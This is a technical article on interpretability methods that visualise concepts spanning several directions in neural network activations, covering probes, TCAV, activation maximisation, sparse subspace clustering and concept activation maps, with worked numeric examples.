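# Visualising concepts that span several directions in a neural network's activations

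## From one direction to several: what has to be visualised

Concept visualisation methods show people what a neural network has learned to represent. In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can recognise, such as stripes, a car wheel or the colour red. The methods produce pictures of how a concept is represented in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Most of them assume that each concept corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, but some concepts span several directions, and a picture made for one direction then shows only part of the concept.

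### Layers, feature vectors and directions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the outputs of the previous layer. Most of the evidence on concept visualisation comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category such as "zebra". In convolutional classifiers, a common kind, a layer's units are arranged in a grid that covers the image. The last such layer of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, has a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 units in each cell. The 2,048 activations in a cell form a feature vector, which summarises what the network has extracted from that part of the picture. A language model has a feature vector for each word or piece of a word instead of each cell.

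*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image classifiers in the online journal Distill, described this geometrically. All possible combinations of activations form an activation space, in which each unit is an axis and any mixture of units is another vector. For a grid layer, analysts often use the units of a single cell as the axes, so every cell of every image gives a point in the same 2,048-dimensional space.

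A direction in this space is a vector v of length 1. To project a feature vector φ onto v, we multiply the two coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The result, written φ · v, is a single number that measures how far φ extends along v. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of several directions, so two directions give a plane and three give a three-dimensional space. Projecting φ onto a plane gives the point in the plane nearest to φ, which takes two numbers to record, and most of the difficulty with concepts of several dimensions comes from needing more than one number.

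### Hue, a property that one number cannot order

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. If hues are numbered by their angle, 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same red but sit at opposite ends of the scale. Starting the count at green only moves this break to green. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) described the same break for rotations in a plane in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*. As a rotation shrinks to nothing, its angle approaches 0 from one side and 2π from the other. Representing the angle θ by the pair (cos θ, sin θ) removes the break but requires a second dimension. Zhou and colleagues argued that networks fit continuous codes more easily. In one of their tests, on rotations in three dimensions, the codes with breaks gave mean errors up to 6 to 14 times higher.

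There is good evidence so far that some trained networks lay hue out in a ring. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined three open models that take images as well as text: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. For each of 100 hues spaced evenly around the wheel, they averaged the feature vectors of synthetic images in that hue, then subtracted the overall average. In Qwen, the 100 vectors form a closed loop, and the pattern of similarities among them is nearly the same in the other two models (correlations of 0.93 to 0.98). The loop is uneven, with the greens crowded together, and it is not a flat circle. Similarity between two hues falls until they are about 90 degrees apart, then rises again in places, which suggests that the loop bends through more than two dimensions.

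The evidence is weaker for models that never see an image. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports hints that an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns passages into vectors, arranges colours in a cycle of hues rather than by wavelength, much as some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) found little agreement between human colour distances and the similarities among colour descriptions inside six models, five of them text-only. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the agreement ranged from about 0 to 0.2, peaking in the early to intermediate layers and falling sharply towards the output. The human distances cover lightness and saturation as well as hue, so a low score does not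 rule out a ring of hues, but it does mean that researchers should check a given layer for a ring before assuming one is there.

"Red" behaves well enough as one direction, although "hue", the property of which red is one value, does not. Savietto and colleagues took the vectors for six colours and swapped one for another inside the models as they processed photographs. For example, they removed the "red" component from the activations and added the same amount of "blue". The models' answers then matched the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of 300 swaps, depending on the model.

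### Three tools for a single direction

The oldest concept-level tool starts from examples that a person supplies. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images for contrast. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer and train a linear classifier, often called a probe, to separate the two sets. The probe's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this surface and points to the side with the striped images.

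The next step measures what that direction does to a prediction. Let f(x) be the activations that input x produces at the layer, and let h be the score of a class such as "zebra" as a function of those activations. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a little along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here ∇h is the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each activation. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, then counts signs over all images of the class:

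TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class images)

A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step towards stripes raises the network's zebra output for nine in ten zebra pictures. The score doesn't measure how large the rise is. A meaningless vector also gets a score, because the probe will find some boundary for any set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

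That test guards against noise but not against a vector that represents the wrong thing. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes in ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they collected pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. Although the second probe was trained without any pictures of the object, it detected the object with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of what the ordinary probe had picked up was scenery, which could not be inferred from its accuracy. The obvious remedy is to look at the direction, as the other two tools do.

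One of them is the projection map. Take the feature vector φ(i, j) at each cell of the grid and project it on the concept direction:

m(i, j) = φ(i, j) · v

The values can be enlarged to the size of the picture to show where the direction is active. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues drew such maps for probes, using a version of v with separate weights for each cell. They found that the probe for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because it was detecting sky. The same projection also ranks whole images. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by the cosine of the angle between their activations and v, which puts real inputs in which the concept is strong at the top of the list. When they ranked striped images by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. Real inputs chosen this way are called prototypes.

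The remaining tool makes its own pictures. Activation maximisation, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace back to Erhan, Bengio and others, searches for the input that most excites a chosen part of the network:

x̂ = arg maxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

The term a(x) is the response of interest and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes each pixel slightly to raise the total, while the network's weights stay fixed. Without the penalty, each step is x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x, where ε is a small step size. This tends to produce high-frequency patterns that activate the unit but that people can't recognise. Practitioners therefore blur the image between steps, penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image at random so that only patterns robust to these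 changes survive. To visualise a direction instead of a unit, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set a(x) = f(x) · v ÷ |f(x)|, which is largest when the activations point the same way as v.

### Attribution and completeness

*Feature Visualization* distinguishes between two kinds of question that these tools help answer. Generated images and prototypes show what a part of the network responds to. Attribution shows which part of a given input, or of the network's internal state, accounts for a particular response. An attribution method divides one score, such as the score for "police van", among pixels, grid cells or concepts. Any of these may receive a negative share if it counted against the class.

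Completeness is the requirement that the shares add up to the score. For example, if a class scores 10, three concepts could have shares of 7, 4 and −1. The projection map of a linear probe can meet this requirement exactly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues spread the probe's constant term evenly over the cells so that the map's values sum to the probe's output. TCAV scores are not shares of a total, so a class can score 0.9 for stripes and 0.8 for grass.

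Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, extended the completeness requirement from pixels to concepts, so that the relevances of the concepts add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They present this as a guarantee that the explanation stays tied to the model. It guarantees less than it may seem to, because a rule that gave the entire score to one concept and nothing to the others would also meet the requirement. Completeness ensures that the explanation leaves out no part of the score, but not that the division among concepts follows the network's computation.

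### Four definitions of a concept

How concepts are divided depends on what counts as a concept. Vielhaben and colleagues compare four definitions, each of which includes the previous one as a special case.

The strictest view equates a concept with a single unit, so nothing needs to be discovered. This choice is not arbitrary, because *Feature Visualization* found that randomly chosen directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single units did. However, the same article shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, which are hard to describe as one concept.

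The next definition allows a concept to be a mixture of units but requires all concept directions to be perpendicular. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, produces concepts of this type. Perpendicular directions make the arithmetic easier, but ordinary training does not enforce them, and the directions of related concepts tend not to be perpendicular. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, whose vectors are usually far from perpendicular.

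If directions need not be perpendicular, any direction may be a concept, and this definition includes concept activation vectors. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial bank of 28 edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, then tried to recover these three properties from the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA), which requires perpendicular directions, missed the angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which does not, found all three. Dey and colleagues suggest this constraint as a possible reason. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, PCA missed two of seven expected properties, including the contrast between green and red, while ICA found all seven.

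The most general of the four definitions lets a concept be a subspace of any dimension, at any angle to the others. Vielhaben and colleagues adopt it and find their subspaces with sparse subspace clustering. They argue that a concept need not be more general than a linear subspace at the last grid layer of many classifiers, because only averaging and one weighted sum follow that layer, and these operations can use only linear structure. They also report that it takes far fewer subspaces than single directions to cover a given portion of the prediction. This is partly because a subspace of five directions covers more of the space than one direction does. The argument no longer holds at earlier layers, where non-linear steps follow. For example, a subspace that contains the loop of hues also contains many points that are nowhere near the loop.

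### What changes when the concept is a subspace

Given n concept subspaces, the feature vector at a cell splits into one part for each:

φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + φ⊥

The last term lies in the orthogonal complement, the directions at right angles to every concept, and contains whatever the concepts leave out. The split is unique only if no subspace overlaps with the span of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues require only that no two subspaces overlap, which is not quite enough. Three different lines in one plane meet that condition, but a vector in the plane can be split among them in infinitely many ways.

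With a single direction, each concept part is a number times v, so that number describes it fully. With a subspace, the part φ₁ has both a length and a direction within the subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues use the length |φ₁| to measure how strongly the concept is expressed. The direction, φ₁ ÷ |φ₁|, gives the position within the concept. In an idealised plane of hue, a vivid red patch and a vivid blue patch have the same strength but different positions, and a greyish red patch has the same position as the vivid red but less strength. A map of strength alone would colour the two vivid patches identically.

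The probe can fail before any map is made. Suppose the hues form an even ring around the point for grey. The ring's mean is its centre, so the coloured and grey examples have the same mean, and no straight boundary within that plane separates them. Sensitivity has a similar problem, because the formula for S(x) needs a single direction v. Kim and colleagues could confirm that "red" matters for fire engines, but the same test for "hue" gives a positive or negative answer depending on which hue's direction is used as v.

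Activation maximisation has a definite target when the concept is a single direction. For a subspace, the natural objective is the strength |φ₁|, which in the ideal ring every hue can maximise equally well. The search returns an image of one hue, without showing that other hues would have scored as well. Repeating the search is of limited help because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, different random starts often lead to similar images. Prototypes carry the same risk, since the nine strongest real images often shown for a unit may all illustrate just one of the several types of input that excite it.

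Relevance separates from strength too. Let w be the weights that turn the final feature vector into a class score, and let w₁ be the projection of w on the concept's subspace. The relevance of the concept is then

r₁ = φ₁ · w = |φ₁| |w₁| cos θ

where θ is the angle between φ₁ and w₁. If the concept has only one direction, relevance is the signed projection times a constant, and a map of one is a rescaled map of the other. In a plane θ can take any value. Say that w₁ for "fire engine" points towards red and has length 2. A red patch of strength 1 contributes 2, a cyan patch of the same strength contributes −2, and a patch a quarter-turn away contributes nothing. Vielhaben and colleagues measured how closely the two quantities go together in a version of ResNet50, over ten ImageNet classes. The correlation between the positive part of a concept's relevance map and its strength map averaged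 0.45. They read this as a sanity check passed, which is fair, but a correlation of that size also leaves most of the variation in relevance unexplained by strength, so an analyst needs both maps.

The first step is therefore to find the subspace. The next steps are to show where and in which inputs the network expresses the concept, and then to attribute predictions to it at the final layer and at earlier ones. The steps after that are to generate images of the concept and plot its shape. The last step is to test whether any of these pictures reflects what the network computes.

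## Finding the subspace

A probe can find a concept direction from labelled examples. Without labels, the usual way to find single directions is to run principal component analysis (PCA) on feature vectors from many images and treat each resulting direction as a concept. Subspaces are harder to find because the analyst must work out both the subspaces and which feature vectors belong to each one. Knowing either would make the other easy to find.

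In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) group the feature vectors and then fit a subspace to each group. Their later method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD, 2023), finds subspaces in almost the same way and differs mainly in how the analyst then uses them.

### From images to subspaces

The analyst first chooses a layer and a set of images, which may come from one class, several classes or the whole training set. The network processes the images, and the analyst randomly samples the feature vectors at that layer. ResNet50's last grid layer produces 49 vectors per image, so 300 images give a pool of 14,700. The later steps don't use information about which image or grid cell a vector came from.

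The next step is to write each vector as a weighted sum of the others. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) explain in *Sparse Subspace Clustering* that in a five-dimensional subspace, five other vectors are generally enough to rebuild any given one, whereas a sum that includes vectors from other subspaces usually needs more. A sum with few non-zero weights should therefore consist of vectors from the right subspace. Finding the sum with the fewest non-zero weights is computationally intractable, so Elhamifar and Vidal minimise the total of the weights' absolute values, which also tends to make most of them zero.

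Real activations are noisy and don't lie exactly in subspaces. SSCCD and MCD therefore use the elastic net, a variant for which You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, developed a fast solver. For each feature vector φⱼ, it chooses the weights cᵢⱼ on the other vectors that minimise

λ Σᵢ |cᵢⱼ| + ((1 − λ)/2) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ² + (γ/2) |φⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢⱼφᵢ|², with cⱼⱼ = 0

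The last term is the error left after rebuilding φⱼ, and γ sets its weight. The condition cⱼⱼ = 0 prevents φⱼ from being used to rebuild itself. SSCCD and MCD both use γ = 10, and Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD's results barely changed for values between 5 and 50.

λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the first two terms. The absolute values favour a few links per vector. These links rarely join two subspaces, but there can be so few that the vectors of one subspace fall into unconnected groups. The squares favour many small links, which keep the vectors of a subspace connected. With squares alone, however, links between subspaces are guaranteed not to occur only if the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Independence also means that every feature vector splits into concept parts in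 only one way.

Solving this problem for thousands of vectors would be slow if each solution had to be computed from all the other vectors. You et al. show that φᵢ receives a non-zero weight exactly when its dot product with the remaining error, multiplied by γ, has an absolute value greater than λ. Their solver works on a small set of candidates, uses the remaining error to choose which vectors to add or remove, and repeats until there are none to add. They prove that it reaches the optimum in a finite number of rounds.

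Vielhaben and colleagues then remove outliers. A vector that belongs to no subspace tends to need large weights, so they drop vectors whose weights have a total size above the 75th percentile and solve the problem again for the rest. About a quarter of the sample therefore has no influence on the concepts.

The weights define a graph with one node per feature vector. The link between two nodes has strength

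wᵢⱼ = |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|

which counts a connection if either vector helps to rebuild the other. Spectral clustering cuts this graph into groups with weak links between them. It gives each node coordinates taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, then runs k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. If there are no false links, the groups are simply the disconnected pieces of the graph, and counting them gives the number of concepts. Otherwise, the analyst can look for the largest gap between successive eigenvalues or fix the number in advance. Most of the SSCCD experiments fixed it at five. For the basketball class, one of the five didn't reach its activation threshold in any test image, which suggests that five was too many there.

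Finally, PCA within each group gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the group varies along them. To decide how many to keep, both methods use a heuristic that Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971, which counts the eigenvalues (the variances along the directions) that are large relative to the biggest. For example, if the variances are 10, 6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the cutoff is 5 per cent of the largest, the methods keep the first two directions, which span the concept subspace.

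### A case with five points

Five vectors in three dimensions are enough to show how the grouping works. A, B and C lie in a horizontal plane, while D and E lie on a line that slopes out of it. Because there is no noise, we can rebuild each vector exactly from the others while minimising the sum of the absolute weights.

| Vector | Combination with the smallest total weight |
|---|---|
| A = (1, 0, 0) | C − B |
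| B = (0, 1, 0) | C − A |
| C = (1, 1, 0) | A + B |
| D = (0, 1, 1) | ½ E |
| E = (0, 2, 2) | 2 D |

A also equals C − B + 2D − E, because 2D − E is zero, but the absolute weights in that sum come to 5 instead of 2, so it is not the minimum. The links among A, B and C all have strength 2, the link between D and E has strength 2.5, and no link joins the two sets. PCA then recovers the plane from the first set and the line from the second. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the weights always group this way for independent subspaces, provided that the remaining vectors in each subspace still span it. The plane and the line are independent because their dimensions, 2 and 1, add up to 3, the dimension of the space they span together.

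Clustering by distance can fail on the same points. D is 1 away from B but √2 away from E, so a method that keeps joining nearest neighbours groups D with the points in the plane and leaves E on its own. Scaling every vector to length 1 first makes D and E identical, but k-means still groups the points wrongly. B is 45 degrees from the line through D and E and 90 degrees from A, so the best division into two k-means clusters puts B with D and E. K-means finds groups of points gathered around a centre, and the vectors in a subspace need not form such a group.

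### Measuring how far apart two subspaces are

Two concept directions have one angle between them, but two subspaces need a list of principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in subspace U and any vector in subspace V. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the pair that gave the first, and so on:

cos θₖ = max u · v

Here u and v are unit vectors in U and V, each perpendicular to all the earlier choices from its own subspace. There are m angles, where m is the smaller of the two subspaces' dimensions. If the columns of matrices U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV, which standard software computes in one step.

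SSCCD combines the angles into the Grassmann distance, and MCD divides this by √m:

d = √(θ₁² + … + θₘ²)  Δ = d ÷ √m

The scaling matters because the unscaled distance grows with the number of dimensions. Two perpendicular lines have d = π/2, or about 1.57, while two perpendicular subspaces of 44 dimensions have d = 10.4. The scaled distance is 1.57 in both cases. For the plane and line above, the only principal angle is 45 degrees, so both formulas give 0.79. Both formulas give 0 for a line inside a plane, although the two are different subspaces, so an analyst should report the dimensions along with the distance.

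### Which images to use

Images from a single class are suited to explaining how a network recognises that class, while an analyst looking for concepts that several classes share can pool their images. The two approaches can give similar results. Vielhaben and colleagues applied SSCCD to VGG16, an older image classifier, using images of beach wagons, pickups, tow trucks and trailer trucks. They extracted four concepts from each class and four more from the pooled images, then labelled all 20 by eye. When they sorted the concepts by Grassmann distance to the trailer truck's "wheel" concept, the wheel concepts were next to one another, apart from the backgrounds. On test images, the wheel concepts from different sources marked nearly the same regions. This is good evidence that a wheel subspace doesn't depend much on which vehicles are in the images, although the experiment covered only four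 similar classes in one network.

Pooling may hide finer differences. Vielhaben and colleagues found concepts for the chin, nose and hairline in a ResNet50 trained on celebrity faces, using only images labelled "male". For each face, they measured the smallest angle between its feature vectors and the concept, relative to the typical angle within the concept's own group. They counted the concept as present if this value was below 1. The averages for the three concepts were 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 on male faces and 0.99, 1.05 and 1.01 on female faces. They conclude that the concepts are highly specific. All three averages are higher on female faces, but the differences are small and the averages happen to fall around the cut-off, so "slightly different noses" is a safer description than two separate concepts.

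### Which clustering method, and whether to make subspaces perpendicular

An analyst can change MCD's clustering method without changing the other steps. Vielhaben and colleagues compared four versions on ten ImageNet classes, using the last grid layer of a more recently trained ResNet50. Each version used as many concepts as it needed to cover half of the class weight vector's squared length. This took about 5 subspaces for the standard version and 147 single directions for PCA. The last column shows the scaled distance Δ between pairs of concepts for the same class.

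| Version | Average dimensions | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace clustering | 44.2 | 1.19 |
| k-means | 74.7 | 0.83 |
| Subspace clustering, made perpendicular | 44.2 | 1.57 |
| PCA on all vectors | 1 | 1.57 |

K-means is simpler and faster, but its concepts are larger and closer together. Random subspaces of these sizes in a 2,048-dimensional space would be about 1.4 apart, so the k-means concepts overlap far more than chance would predict, while the subspace clusters overlap somewhat more than chance. Vielhaben and colleagues also looked at prototypes from the basketball, golden retriever and airliner classes, and judged the k-means concepts to be very broad and hard to tell apart. That judgement is subjective, but together with the distances it makes a reasonable case for subspace clustering.

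When the subspaces are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the concept parts add up to the squared length of the feature vector, so no part can be longer than the vector itself. To get this property, Vielhaben and colleagues add the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that covers most of the class weight vector, and rotate each new subspace to make it perpendicular to all those already chosen.

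In the five-point example, if we take the plane first and require the concepts to be perpendicular, the line through (0, 1, 1) has to become the vertical line through (0, 0, 1). D, which expressed only the line concept, is then split equally between the plane and line concepts. In the ResNet50 test, when the concepts were perpendicular, one concept per class covered a sizeable part of the image and the others were almost inactive. On a golden retriever, both perpendicular versions assigned the head and the fur to a single concept, while the standard version separated them.

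Free subspaces also have a drawback. When two concepts' subspaces are close together, a short feature vector may split into two long parts that nearly cancel. For example, if two lines in a plane are 10 degrees apart, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to one of them has parts of length about 5.7 and 5.8 along the lines. A map of strength would then show both concepts as intense where the activation is modest. Principal angles can be used to identify this problem in advance, so it makes sense to compute them before drawing any maps.

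### How many dimensions to keep

A subspace with too few dimensions loses some of the concept's values, while one with too many includes noise and parts of neighbouring concepts. In the extreme case, a single concept's subspace covers the whole activation space and so explains nothing. The eigenvalue heuristic gives a consistent number of dimensions, but that number depends on the sample. If nearly all the images show red and orange objects, hue will vary mostly along one direction, and the second direction of the hue plane may fall below the cut-off.

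The result also depends on whether PCA subtracts the group's mean first, as most software does. A concept subspace passes through the origin, but centred PCA measures variation around the mean. For a group containing only (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0), centred PCA returns the second axis and discards the first, which accounts for most of each vector. Uncentred PCA keeps both axes if the cut-off is low enough.

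To see what the extra dimensions contribute, an analyst can redraw the maps with only the first principal component of each subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues did this for SSCCD and found that the first component often showed a concept's main theme. They argue that single directions can be useful when taken from a known subspace, which avoids the duplicates that PCA on all the vectors produces.

### One concept with many values, or several concepts

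A group of feature vectors that needs two dimensions may represent one concept with a range of values, or two concepts with one direction each. In the five-point example, C could be a third value of the same concept as A and B, or a grid cell where two separate concepts, A and B, happen to occur together. A and B are linked only through C, because without it neither can be rebuilt from the remaining vectors. Concepts that often appear in the same cell can therefore end up in one subspace, even if the network processes them separately.

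In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) treat a single unit as responding to several concepts. They choose a unit near the end of InceptionV3, an image classifier, and collect the 100 images that activate it most. They average each image's feature vectors over the spatial grid, then group these averages by Euclidean distance, merging the closest groups until the next merge would exceed a chosen threshold. They then run k-means with the resulting number of clusters. Finally, they discard outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, and scale the mean of each remaining cluster to length 1 to get a concept vector.

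One unit in the study responds to both apples and sports. At a threshold of 15, the procedure finds a cluster for each, plus a small cluster of net-like patterns that the researchers discard. The images that project most strongly onto one of the two resulting vectors show only apples, and those for the other show only sports scenes. In a test with vectors from eight units, eight people had to pick out the image that showed a different concept from the rest, and they succeeded every time. The split between apples and sports is convincing because they are clearly not two values of one property.

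Another unit responds to underwater scenes, and the number of clusters depends on the threshold. Between about 14 and 17, there are two clusters, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. Above 17, they merge. O'Mahony and colleagues take this as a hint that some concepts may vary continuously instead of being separate. The distances alone don't determine whether these are two concepts or a single underwater concept that may include divers, so the analyst decides by setting the threshold.

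When a method breaks one concept into fragments, several of the concepts it finds have prototypes that people would give the same name, and each fragment is active for only some varieties of the original concept. In VGG16, PCA on all the basketball images produced separate directions for colourful shirts, which SSCCD covered with one subspace. PCA also produced two directions for the noses of golden retrievers and none for the ball. Comparing distances between PCA's directions won't reveal these fragments, because PCA makes its directions perpendicular whether or not they belong to the same concept.

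When a method merges unrelated patterns, the prototypes fall into separate groups, such as apples and football pitches, with nothing between them. Prototypes alone may miss a gap, so researchers can also check where the feature vectors lie within the subspace. If the vectors cluster around two directions with a gap between them, that favours two concepts, while a continuous spread favours one. A spread isn't conclusive, because two independent concepts that appear together in varying amounts also fill a plane. Researchers have developed formal tests of whether a subspace can be broken down into simpler parts.

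### Learning a partition of the whole space

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides a language model's activation space into perpendicular subspaces that together cover all of it, rather than grouping feature vectors. Huang and Hahn reason that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". Such features can share a small subspace without interfering, whereas features that often occur together need separate subspaces.

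To find the division, Huang and Hahn train a matrix R that rotates the activations (and may reflect them), then cut the rotated coordinates into blocks. In each block, they find every activation's nearest neighbour among the others and adjust R to make those distances small:

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾), with RᵀR = I

Here ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the nth rotated activation in block s, n* is its nearest neighbour in that block, and N is the number of activations. The condition on R prevents R from shrinking the whole space.

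A small example shows why short distances indicate a good division. Suppose three mutually exclusive features have directions in the horizontal plane, and two more lie along the vertical axis. Each activation combines one feature from each set, in varying amounts. If one block is the horizontal plane, the activations within it lie on three lines, so they have close neighbours. If a block combines the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the activations spread over the whole plane formed by those axes, so their neighbours are further away.

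The sizes of the blocks are unknown, so the method begins with small, equal ones. During training, it estimates the mutual information between pairs of blocks, which measures how much one block's activation reveals about the other's. It merges pairs whose mutual information, adjusted for block size, exceeds a threshold, and training continues until no such pair remains. In an artificial network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, six blocks of two dimensions merged into two blocks of six, one for each group. With 160 and 400 features, the result only came close to the true division, mostly because the training of R stalled before reaching the best solution.

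Huang and Hahn also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. At one layer, they found separate subspaces for the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. To check that the model uses these subspaces, they replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from a different text. They did this at points where earlier research had established what information the model carries. The effects were concentrated in fewer subspaces, on average, than with any of five other ways of dividing the space. Some small subspaces had no clear interpretation. The language model experiments started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so a concept that needs only two or three would share its block with others.

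Subspace clustering and Huang and Hahn's method can disagree on the same data. Take three features that never occur together and have three different directions in one plane. Subspace clustering can rebuild each vector from another on the same line, so it tends to return three one-dimensional concepts. Huang and Hahn's method tends to return the plane, because the presence of one feature rules out the others. If two perpendicular features occur independently and often together, subspace clustering merges them, while Huang and Hahn's method keeps them apart. Their criterion therefore suits an analyst looking for a property together with its possible values, such as "previous word", but it depends on different properties having perpendicular subspaces. In the ResNet50 comparison, this perpendicularity constraint left little besides one broad concept per class.

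## Showing where a concept is expressed and which inputs express it

Once the analyst has the subspaces, they can measure how strongly the network expresses each concept at each cell of a new image's feature map. For a single direction v, this strength is the projection φ · v, where φ is the cell's feature vector, and it doesn't depend on which other concepts the analyst has found. With subspaces, the analyst splits each feature vector among all the concepts at once, so the result for one concept depends on the others.

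### Splitting a feature vector

The split is a change of coordinates. Place the basis vectors of every concept subspace side by side as the columns of a matrix M, then add basis vectors for the orthogonal complement until M is square. The weights that rebuild a feature vector φ from these columns are

a = M⁻¹φ

and the concept part φₗ is the weighted sum of the columns that belong to concept l. M is the same for every cell of every image, so the analyst inverts it only once.

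Suppose an activation space has four dimensions, concept A is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and concept B is the line through (0, 1, 1, 0). The orthogonal complement of the two concepts together is the fourth axis. When we split φ = (3, 5, 1, 2) among these subspaces, B's part must be (0, 1, 1, 0), because only B contains vectors with a nonzero third coordinate. That accounts for 1 of the 5 in the second coordinate, leaving 4 for A. The table compares this split with the projections of φ onto each subspace separately.

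| | A | B | Complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (3, 5, 1, 2) |
| Separate projections | (3, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (3, 8, 3, 2) |

A's part has length 5 in the split, but the projection on A has length √34, or about 5.83, because A and B are only 45 degrees apart. B's direction lies partly along the second axis, which is in A, so the projection on A also includes the 1 that B's part contributes along that axis. The projection on B is even further off, at three times the length of B's part, because it includes some of A's part. The projections therefore add up to more than the original vector. If A and B were perpendicular, the split and the projections would agree.

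The split can also give the larger value. For (3, 5, −1, 2), B's part is (0, −1, −1, 0), so A's part is (3, 6, 0, 0). Its length is 6.71, while the projection on A still has length 5.83.

If the analyst drops B from the set of concepts, A's part of (3, 5, 1, 2) grows from 5 to 5.83, although neither the network nor the image has changed. Two maps of the same concept are therefore comparable only if the analyst used the same other concepts for both.

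M has an inverse only if the subspaces are jointly independent, which is stricter than requiring that no two of them overlap. If two overlap, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest removing the shared part from both and treating it as another concept, although they never had to do this in their experiments. That remedy doesn't help with three lines in one plane, such as those through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (1, 1) could lie entirely on the third line, or it could be the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with nothing from the third. A map of the third concept would show a bright cell in the first case and an empty one in the second.

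The analyst can check for this problem by testing whether the rank of the combined basis vectors (the number of dimensions they span together) is lower than the sum of the subspaces' dimensions. For the three lines, the rank is 2 and the sum is 3. The problem is unlikely with a few concepts in a large layer. In the ResNet50 comparison, about five subspaces with 44 dimensions each took up roughly 210 of the 2,048 dimensions. The problem is unavoidable if the subspaces' dimensions add up to more than the layer has.

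### From lengths to a map

The concept activation map gives each cell the length of its concept part:

mₗ(i, j) = |φₗ(i, j)|

Lengths have no sign, so (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −1, 0) count equally as expressions of B. For a concept with one direction, this loses the sign that the ordinary projection map keeps. A larger subspace has no single sign to keep, and opposite directions in it may both be values of the concept, as red and cyan are both colours.

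Vielhaben and colleagues scale the map by dividing every feature vector in an image by the length of the longest one. They then enlarge the map to the size of the image with bilinear upsampling. ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid covers a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each value represents a square 32 pixels wide. Upsampling places each value at the centre of its square and gives the pixels in between a weighted average of the nearest values. For example, a pixel halfway between neighbouring centres with values of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.5.

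The enlarged map looks smooth, but it contains no more information than the original 49 numbers. If the outline of the bright area seems to curve along a wheel, the curve comes from the averaging. The location is also less precise than a 32-pixel square, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells, so by the last layer a feature vector depends on a much wider area than its own square.

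Vielhaben and colleagues lay the map over the image as a mask that is transparent where the concept is strong, with contour lines at 0.4 and 0.5. They also draw a map for the orthogonal complement, which is useful because the complement is large. It had more than 1,800 dimensions in the ResNet50 comparison. For an image of a police van, the complement's map covered mainly the background. If it had highlighted the van, the analyst would know that the concepts had missed something there.

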